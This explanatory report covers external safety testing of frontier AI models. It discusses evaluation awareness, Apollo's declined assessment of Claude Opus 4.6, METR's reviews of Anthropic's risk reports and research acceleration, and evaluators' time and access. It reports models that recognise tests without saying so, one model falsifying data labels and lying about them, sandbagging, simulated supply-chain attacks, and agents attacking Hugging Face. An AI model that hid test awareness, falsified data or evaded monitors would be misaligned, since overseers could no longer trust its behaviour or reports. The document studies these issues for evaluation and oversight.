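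Awareness can also make a model look worse. OpenAI warns that a model may act carelessly because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment. A single bad result may therefore overstate how badly the model would behave in real work, although UK AISI's incident in July showed that models sometimes make this mistake about real people.

Apollo met the problem again with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Anthropic called the model its "most aligned" yet. Apollo found low rates of deception but could not rule out that evaluation awareness was part of the reason. Anthropic said the awareness did not undermine its judgement that the model was safe, but was an "urgent sign" that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic.

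### The assessment Apollo declined to give

Anthropic gave Apollo two early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6, on 24 and 26 January 2026. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment. But the model often wrote that it thought it was being tested, and Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

Apollo expected those experiments to take significant time, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, 12 days after Apollo received the first checkpoint. Apollo co-wrote a statement in the system card warning readers not to count the testing as evidence "for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6".

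The LessWrong post *when the evaluator becomes the evaluated a critical analysis* accuses Anthropic of treating this result as "a procedural footnote" when it should have been "a flashing alarm".

Anthropic gave the result its own section in the Opus 4.6 system card, where it wrote that the work with Apollo "did not yield conclusive results". It added that it remained interested in further outside testing and in the "difficult work of navigating evaluation awareness". Elsewhere in the card, it acknowledged that the model was good at telling tests from real use and was not consistently open about it.

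The criticism is fairer when applied to the card's emphasis. The abstract describes Opus 4.6 as well aligned on the basis of safety evaluations, without mentioning that Apollo, an outside specialist, had found its own tests uninformative. The card's phrase "did not yield conclusive results" is also milder than Apollo's own statement that it declined to provide any formal assessment.

UK AISI tested an early snapshot of the same model over three working days. Instead of refusing as Apollo did, it reported finding no sabotage of safety research and listed reasons for caution, including evaluation awareness. A qualified result gives readers more detail than a refusal, but it is easier to mistake for a pass because they may remember the finding and forget the qualification.

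When an evaluator declines to give an assessment, outsiders should think no better or worse of the model than they did before the tests. They should not take even partial reassurance from the preliminary finding of no egregious misalignment. The decision does show that the evaluator's existing tests no longer worked on that model in the time available. A developer that wanted to claim good behaviour would need other evidence.

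Some of Apollo's tests don't have this weakness. A model that recognises a test might hide an ability, but it can't score well by faking an ability it lacks. On the day Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Apollo reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had near-perfect scores on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research and outperformed humans.

### When a model stops mentioning the test

Apollo's July 2026 result for GPT-5.6 Sol looked like progress. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol expressed awareness of an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. Two months earlier, Meta's Muse Spark had shown the highest rate of awareness Apollo had ever seen. Apollo found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models.

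But a model can recognise a test without writing that down. UK AISI found good evidence of this in Opus 4.6, which was better than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, at recognising tests but mentioned them less often. Opus 4.6 mentioned evaluation in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for Opus 4.5. When AISI showed it a real conversation and a simulated one, it picked out the simulation 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 50% for guessing. When AISI showed the models a single simulated interaction and asked about it, Opus 4.6 recognised it as a test 45.5% of the time and Opus 4.5 did so 12.5% of the time.

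Anthropic found a similar gap when it examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview. Apollo reports that this activity indicated unspoken awareness of a test 6.5% of the time, about eight times as often as the model expressed that awareness.

A model may write down less of its reasoning without deliberately hiding anything. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, produced shorter chains of thought than Sol and left them empty or nearly empty more often. However, Astra was also far better at controlling what it wrote. When OpenAI told the models to follow a rule about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of chains of thought of around 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. The models were following instructions, so the test does not show that Astra hides its reasoning by choice.

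Sol's 16% calls for caution for two other reasons. On OpenAI's own tests, Sol reasoned slightly more than GPT-5.5 about how it would be graded, rewarded or monitored, which OpenAI calls "metagaming". It is also unclear how Apollo arrived at the 16%, because OpenAI states in its later card for Astra that Apollo had no access to Sol's chain of thought. Apollo may have counted remarks elsewhere in the model's output, but then the figure would miss any awareness that appeared only in hidden reasoning.

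Sol also often misjudged the tests it noticed, completely misunderstanding what Apollo was measuring in about 70% of samples from one sandbagging test. Such a mistake may make a model behave unnaturally without making it look better. In another test, Apollo gave Sol a reason to answer questions incorrectly, and its accuracy did not drop. This is modest evidence against sandbagging, though Sol's awareness of being tested may have affected the result.

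### Seventeen false labels in 10,000 runs

Apollo found that Astra misbehaved very rarely but showed a high rate of awareness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three days of testing in six environments, with the chain of thought visible on two of the days. In one environment, the model had to label data for a simulated study of AI welfare. Astra falsified labels in 0.17% of runs (17 of 10,000), whereas Sol had falsified them in 36% (36 of 100).

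Chance cannot explain a difference that large. Apollo also ran 20,000 control runs in which the instructions explained how inaccurate data would harm the welfare of the models under study. Astra falsified nothing in these runs, whereas at the earlier rate about 34 of them would have contained false labels. This suggests that the falsification was a choice rather than random error, although the explanation may have made the model more careful. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction.

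If Apollo had tested Astra only 100 times, as it did Sol, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no false labels. Even a perfectly realistic test can miss rare deception if the evaluator runs it too few times.

The LessWrong post *openai s astra alignment claims are dubious and there is* cites the false labels and UK AISI's finding of simulated supply-chain attacks as strong evidence of misalignment. The attacks are much stronger evidence than the false labels. UK AISI saw malicious actions in up to 12% of runs when it had not stated whether internet access was allowed. Apollo's 17 cases show that Astra sometimes falsifies data and lies about it, but they are compatible with a large improvement over Sol.

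Apollo would not vouch for that improvement. At the second-highest setting for reasoning effort, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, it did so in 50.6%. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo said the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

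A negative result on these tests makes frequent, careless deception in the tested settings less likely, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a model deceives only when it is confident that nobody is testing it.

### More realistic tests

One remedy is to build tests that a model cannot distinguish from ordinary work. OpenAI's deployment simulation takes real past conversations, removes the last turn, and has the new model write it. For internal coding tasks, another model imitates the tools the new model tries to use.

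OpenAI found very little metagaming when it tested Sol this way. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. A judge shown a real run and a simulated one was asked to pick the real one, and it chose the simulation 42.6% of the time. With a perfect simulation, that figure would be about 50%.

Astra received 53% fewer flags than Sol for seriously misaligned actions in these tasks. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI excluded every case where either model had expressed awareness. This is better evidence of improvement than the false labels, because the tasks were more realistic and the result did not depend on runs with visible awareness, though unspoken awareness could still have affected it. A model also seldom has much to gain from deception in ordinary coding tasks, so simulating them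 may miss the behaviour that Apollo's scenarios provoke.

### Looking inside the model

White-box access lets evaluators examine or change a model's internal activity as well as read its output. Anthropic used this access to suppress internal signals associated with evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Apollo reports that certain kinds of misaligned behaviour then increased somewhat. Along with the o3 experiment, this is the most direct evidence that ordinary tests can make models look better behaved than they are.

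Apollo wants external evaluators to have the same tools developers use, including access to internal activity and versions of a model with awareness suppressed. The evidence supports this request, since neither experiment would have been possible with ordinary customer access, though Apollo sells its testing expertise and so has an interest in asking. Suppressing awareness may also disturb other parts of the model's reasoning, so some of the extra misbehaviour could be a side effect.

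These methods are also still poor at proving that nothing is hidden. The LessWrong post *claude opus 4 6 system card part 2 frontier alignment* quotes Anthropic's admission that subtle, unspoken sandbagging "could easily go undetected" by one of its checks on Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic looked for drops in performance over training and had people review suspicious transcripts.

### Testing before training is finished

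Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes examining earlier checkpoints as well as the finished model. Apollo argues that a scheming model can escape detection only if it chooses well when to scheme and its reasoning is too opaque for evaluators to predict what it would do in other situations. A less developed checkpoint might not meet both conditions, so evaluators could catch it.

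Training might also remove the evidence of a problem without fixing it. A developer that sees alarming reasoning may train the model on examples of nicer reasoning. Each correction may be sensible, but after enough of them the model could learn to produce reasoning that doesn't alarm anyone. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to review the training data and the developer's decisions as well as the checkpoints. As a start, developers could run Apollo's tests on their own checkpoints and send back the transcripts. The work could happen during training, so it need not delay a release.

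This proposal has the least evidence behind it. Apollo says it is very uncertain, though it thinks scheming is likely to be easier to detect during training. Some of OpenAI's findings fit the argument. On several tests, Sol's visible metagaming decreased significantly during training, and Astra's control over its chain of thought grew. But nobody has yet shown that testing an early checkpoint exposed a scheming model that tests of the final model would have missed.

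The closest thing to an example is the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, in which Apollo saw severe deception. Anthropic attributed most of it to a fault it later addressed. Tests of the finished model alone could not fully establish whether the training had removed the tendency to deceive or taught the model when to hide it. An outsider who had followed the model through training, and knew what Anthropic had changed and why, would have had a better chance of knowing.

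## Judging a developer's risk report from company evidence

When tests can't establish whether a model is dangerous, an evaluator can read the developer's risk report, ask for the evidence behind it and judge whether that evidence supports the conclusion. The evaluator depends on the developer's own records of matters such as how it trained the model, what its monitors caught and how much work its staff hand over to AI.

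METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports this way. It usually agreed that the risk was low, but found one report's evidence inadequate. It also found that Anthropic had been less certain in private than in public about how much AI was speeding up its research.

### The pilot on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published the first of these reports in October 2025, as practice for duties it might later have under its safety policy. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means a misaligned model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They based their conclusion on claims that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

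METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR checked that report. Anthropic shared a full draft, a critique by one of its teams, sample data from its alignment tests, and the internal evidence it had used to place Opus 4 below a danger threshold. It also let METR ask Apollo Research what Apollo had seen in the early Opus 4 checkpoint. METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist like the one OpenAI had answered for GPT-5.

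This time METR also got permission to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, and Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the checklist. One interview is weak evidence, but a company that expects such interviews has more reason to answer carefully.

Anthropic first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to hide alarming reasoning. When METR followed up to ask for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

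The correction was directly relevant to METR's main objection. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could hardly carry out a deceptive plan without writing it down. METR thought that a model might learn to misbehave, or to recognise a test, by something closer to instinct. Training that discouraged it from writing down bad intentions would make this more likely.

METR also gave little weight to trials in which Anthropic's auditors found flaws that colleagues had planted in models. The planted flaws were broad and easy to trigger, so finding them was weak evidence that the auditors would notice a subtle one.

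METR graded each problem by whether it threatened the report's conclusion. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version lists nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the others. METR found no critical issues, the grade for problems severe enough to make it disagree with the conclusion. Its agreement depended a good deal on Opus 4's limited abilities, a reason that would become less useful for later models.

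### Two reports on Opus 4.6

In early 2026 METR reviewed two arguments about Claude Opus 4.6, the model that Apollo had declined to assess. One was the case made in a new sabotage report that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR agreed with that conclusion, although it found several of the supporting claims weak.

METR mainly questioned whether Anthropic's alignment tests would have caught a problem. The model might have recognised that it was being tested, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, so they could have missed more. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

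The second argument was in the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In a review dated 8 May, METR (2026) drew on the report and non-public material and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim.

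Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Its earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

Suppose a company asks 20 randomly chosen employees whether a model could do a colleague's job, and all 20 say no. At 95% confidence, the share of all staff who would say yes could still be as high as 14%. Yes-or-no answers can also miss large improvements, since a model could go from saving an hour a week to saving a day a week without changing anyone's answer.

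Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In the example, if one of the 20 had left the question blank but would have said yes, the upper limit would rise from 14% to about 22%. Such errors are easy to make and fix, but readers of the published summary could not have noticed this one.

Even a careful survey can mislead if it asks only about speed. METR (2026) tried to separate how much faster people worked from how much more value they produced in its own larger survey of AI use, published three days later. The two can differ because someone may use AI to quickly finish extra tasks that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing, and so work much faster without accomplishing much more.

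METR's other large objection was that Anthropic's argument overlooked what could happen before full automation. AI could greatly speed up AI research while humans still did an essential part of it, and this could also be dangerous. By November, METR thought such a speed-up was well under way at Anthropic.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because it had since run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because no one had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field. Anthropic had released the model about three months before METR's review, so most of the evidence that persuaded METR did not exist when Anthropic was deciding whether to release it.

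METR assessed Anthropic's planned changes to the section in a second review, but still directs readers to its review of the original text. This seems right, because a verdict on the corrected version alone would not show how good Anthropic's argument was before outsiders examined it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report still relied substantially on private evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep that evidence private.

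### Four companies over one month

A review of one company's report doesn't help anyone judge its competitors. So for the Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same period, 16 February to 16 March. It also set its own question, whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, instead of starting from a developer's argument.

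Each company gave METR access to its best internal models, along with private information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about the industry.

METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity: which harmful actions agents could take, whether they might attempt them, and whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards. METR also drew on one of the exercises in which outsiders probed a company's internal monitoring.

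METR's main conclusion was that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust, meaning able to withstand serious security and monitoring efforts. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

This is better evidence than a review of a developer's argument, because METR chose the question and ran tests itself. But until a company approved the use of its information, it could have withdrawn without the public learning of it. If a company with bad results had withdrawn, the industry would have looked better to readers than it did to METR.

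### Is Anthropic's research speeding up?

Six months later, METR published a much closer study of one company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the work of building better AI. If the effect is large, each model could help produce the next one sooner, leaving less time to check either.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR calling its access "unprecedented". That access included forecasts for a future model and benchmark scores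 for models Anthropic had not released.

METR did not test those models. It neither asked for nor received access to them, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR's main public measurement therefore relies on scores that Anthropic supplied.

That measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so that unreleased models could go on the same timeline. Since October 2025, scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

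The result depends heavily on how METR did the analysis:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from varying the assumed distribution of task difficulty, which affects how much progress a given rise in scores represents. METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so it is probably better to quote the wider range alongside 1.9.

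METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep and mean that 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic might tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

Mowshowitz reports that adding the newest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Including these models makes it hard to argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and then carried on at the old pace, as a sceptic could if only public models were counted. But outsiders can't check the unreleased models' scores.

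METR's overall judgement of a roughly twofold speed-up drew on more than AECI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version. Most, but not all, of the METR team thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, meaning those with a clear goal and a gradable result. How far this applies to messier work is uncertain, as it is for METR's time horizons.

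### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

A company's research can speed up for ordinary reasons, such as more staff or computing power. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other non-AI factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%. If the total speed-up is twofold and AI accounts for 80% of it, Anthropic without AI would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate.

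The 80% is a subjective estimate, and METR called it substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed on the answer. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Staff who voted with emoji in informal Slack polls said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, consistent with what it had said about the February survey. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the result.

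Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the 12-fold figure may be close to the truth. Cotra works at METR but was writing personally, and neither took part in the assessment nor saw the unredacted version. Cotra starts from the fact that progress comes from both more training compute and better methods. If each normally contributes half, and compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2).

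Better methods require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model these two inputs matter equally, so methods improve at a rate proportional to the square root of labour. Making them improve two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that labour would need to have increased perhaps tenfold by now.

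The model shows how a 12-fold gain at the desk could be compatible with a twofold gain in the product. But Cotra started from the twofold estimate and says that a figure well above or below ten is plausible, so the model doesn't independently confirm either number.

METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described early "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This conclusion is one of the hardest for readers to assess because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

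### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The study also let METR compare Anthropic's private view with its public statements. In the August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that Claude was writing a large majority of the code Anthropic put into production, and that the company's clearest tests had become too easy to measure further gains.

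According to Brinsa, the private version of the report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

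METR's argument was stronger. A difference of 0.03 is trivial compared with a range of uncertainty from below 1.5 to nearly 3. Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate but left out that the company thought the estimate might be wrong. The omission mattered because Anthropic had tied a danger threshold to that number.

Cotra sets out the threshold from the version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic could meet this threshold well before full automation, a possibility METR had accused it in February of overlooking.

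METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the acceleration study, considers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that these models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, judging the situation in November, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

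A mismatch in baselines weakens the case that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The threshold is set relative to Anthropic's fastest earlier rate of progress, but METR compared current progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have included a slow stretch. If the fastest earlier rate was 20% above METR's baseline, a twofold speed-up over that baseline would be about 1.7-fold over the fastest rate. However, Anthropic also meets the threshold if it only expects progress that fast, and METR saw no sign of a slowdown.

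In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's reports, it stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It did not concede that its August statement had been wrong, and nothing public establishes whether METR's work prompted the change in position.

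Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that McCandlish also said AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

### When the developer supplies the evidence

Reviews like these are strongest when they find fault. METR did not have to trust Anthropic about anything else to establish that the February survey did not support the company's conclusion. METR had read both the public and private versions of the August report, so it could also point out that they differed in emphasis. Anthropic could not have gained in either case by supplying more flattering data, unless it had planned to do so from the beginning.

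A reviewer's agreement is weaker evidence, because it depends on the developer's information being accurate and leaving out nothing important. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) had gone into Opus 4. During the 2026 study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and improving its models. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so the decision is not evidence of bad results, but it does mean that the developer had a say in which questions were answered.

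Finding no worrying incidents is reassuring only if the company looked hard for them. Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage was low relied partly on not having found any. In 2025 METR advised the company to put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents and to share them with reviewers.

Reviewers' access to evidence also varies, even between sections of the same report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. For the same report's section on automated research, METR had extensive private data and weeks of contact with staff. The lighter kind of review can find a gap in an argument, but it can't uncover a factual error like the one METR found in 2025 by asking a follow-up question.

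Selective evidence is more worrying when it supports the conclusion the developer wants. Anthropic had conflicting interests on acceleration, because a high figure could impress investors but could also trigger commitments under its safety policy and contradict the August report. METR's estimate was above the company's public statement, so Anthropic evidently did not steer the evidence towards defending that statement. It is harder to rule out that Anthropic's data made progress look faster than it was, though the sources describe no sign of this.

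Once Anthropic releases a model that METR knew only from company scores, Epoch AI or anyone else can check some of the company's data by running the public benchmarks. Outsiders can't do this for a model that stays inside the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model that seemed more powerful than Mythos.

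Forecasts would be another check. METR recommended in 2025 that Anthropic predict its models' performance in advance, so that surprises would be visible. Anthropic showed METR forecasts for a future model during the 2026 study, but the public version leaves them out. If Anthropic had allowed METR to publish even one of them, outsiders could have compared it with the model's scores after release.

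## How much time and access evaluators get

METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took about 11 weeks. Outsiders who test a model before its release usually get three days to three weeks, and they see far less of the company. This began to change in autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises.

### Documented testing windows

Developers often don't publish how long outside evaluators had with a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists cases up to April 2026 where a system card or evaluator's report gives a figure. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked it. The two rows for September 2026 come from METR's review of Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio, one of the evaluators, specialises in biological risks.

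| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | three weeks (METR) or 15 days (OpenAI) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks of work, with access from four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo | under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
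| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days |

The two figures for o3 may not conflict, since three working weeks contain 15 working days. The EU's code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Only the GPT-5 window could have been that long. The table shows no steady trend towards longer windows, but it mixes different evaluators and kinds of test, and it leaves out models with no published testing time.

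The time between the results and the release also matters. METR stopped testing o1-preview on 9 September 2024, and OpenAI released the model on 12 September. If METR had found something alarming on the last day, OpenAI would have had three days to fix it or postpone the launch. For GPT-5, METR had preliminary results six days before the release.

### What a short window rules out

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious problems. They have time to try simple prompts and run existing tests, but usually not to design new tests, build a scaffold that suits the model, or repeat a test that went wrong. Apollo gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it lacked time for new tests.

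Limited time is a bigger problem when the tasks are long. GPT-6 Astra typically needed nearly two days to solve UK AISI's Zero Energy network. An evaluator with three working days could start many runs at once, but wouldn't have time to repeat them if a faulty setting spoiled them all.

Lack of time mainly makes reassuring results less reliable, since a model that fails a task throughout a week of testing may only have lacked the right prompt or tools. Charnock and colleagues point out that more time can also correct results that exaggerate a danger, because evaluators can repeat a surprising test and look for mistakes.

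The list by miclchen gives the length of each window but not the number of people working in it, so it doesn't show how much labour went into each evaluation. Six people working for one week put in twice as much labour as one person working for three weeks.

### Which version outsiders test

Evaluators who get access before release often test an unfinished model. METR, for example, had seven days with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. Developers keep training while outsiders test, so a longer window can mean testing an older version. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much over 20 business days that the test results no longer apply to the version customers get.

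To avoid this, a developer has to finish the model and then wait for the evaluators. This is possible, since OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol. Otherwise, readers have to assume that the last part of training changed nothing important. That assumption is especially doubtful for tests of behaviour, because a developer may spend the last few weeks correcting the behaviour the evaluators saw. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 after Apollo tested an early snapshot.

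Evaluators may also deliberately test a version of the model that customers will never get, such as one that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. This is the right way to find out what the model can do, but it doesn't show whether the commercial product's filters would stop someone from getting the same results.

### Levels of access

With black-box access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the responses. Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, such as the probability it gave each possible next token, and usually permission to fine-tune it. White-box access also lets the evaluator see the model's internal activity.

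Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, that combine these kinds of access with company information. The table compares these levels with what an ordinary customer gets.

| Level | Access to the model | Company information | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | The released version, with safeguards on | Whatever the developer publishes | Does an advertised score reproduce? |
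| AL1 | Black-box access before release, including raw chains of thought, checkpoints, and versions without refusals or filters | System prompt, topics in the training data, details of safeguards, and assertions about internal tests | Does the model have dangerous abilities that are fairly easy to draw out? |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and the scores that safety filters give | Adds detailed test methods and tool settings | How much could a determined user get from the model, and would the safeguards hold? |
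| AL3 | Adds internal activity and full access to the filters | Adds full internal test reports, transcripts and details of the training data | Is the model hiding an ability, and do the company's records support its claims? |

Charnock and colleagues specify at least 20 business days even for AL1, the lowest level. Nearly all the windows in the first table were shorter, so they did not meet AL1 however much the evaluators could see.

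AL1 is a large improvement on customer access. A customer whose request for help with a dangerous experiment is refused can't tell whether the model could have helped. With AL1, evaluators can test this directly on a version trained without refusals, and the raw chain of thought may show that the model had the answer but deliberately withheld it.

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company normally gave evaluators models that were public or ready for release. For GPT-5, it gave several organisations access to the model's chain of thought, and it gave those testing biology and cybersecurity versions with and without safeguards.

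AL2 makes rare behaviour easier to measure. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who can only send prompts would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it once. An evaluator with access to token probabilities can estimate the rate by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens, without waiting for the model to produce it. But this works only for the exact wording the evaluator checks, and the model could give the same answer in many other words. It is also harder with a reasoning model, because the answer depends on a chain of thought that varies from run to run.

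Fine-tuning helps with weak elicitation. If a model still performs badly on a dangerous task after serious training on it, evaluators have much better evidence that it lacks the ability than they would from a week of failed prompts.

AL3 could help answer the questions about hidden awareness and sandbagging that Apollo's usual tests leave open. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Anthropic itself ran the experiments that suppressed evaluation awareness in its models.

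Actual arrangements don't fit neatly into these levels. In its study of research speed, METR had access to some of Anthropic's most sensitive information but not to the unreleased models.

One kind of access often cannot replace another. For instance, an evaluator who can only send prompts may never find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers, even with a full description of the training data. Extra documents are also of little use to an evaluator who has no time to read them.

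Reviewing documents sometimes makes more sense than repeating a test. Before releasing its gpt-oss open-weight models, OpenAI fine-tuned them to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make them. Few organisations outside the major developers have the equipment for such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed its procedure in response to their comments, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

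### Why Apollo thinks final tests come too late

Even unlimited access to a finished model doesn't show evaluators what happened during its development. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

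One argument for giving evaluators earlier access is that developers use their models internally before release, often for a long time. During this period, a misaligned model could start a rogue deployment within the company or tamper with the training of its successor. An evaluator who arrives shortly before release would be too late to prevent either.

Apollo also argues that the risk depends on the company as much as the model. A developer's monitors may miss some of its agents, or the developer may respond badly when a monitor raises an alarm. Nobody can discover these problems by sending prompts to a model. METR had already assessed risk at the company level in its Frontier Risk Report, which it describes as "entity-based rather than model-specific" and designed to be repeated periodically instead of following release dates.

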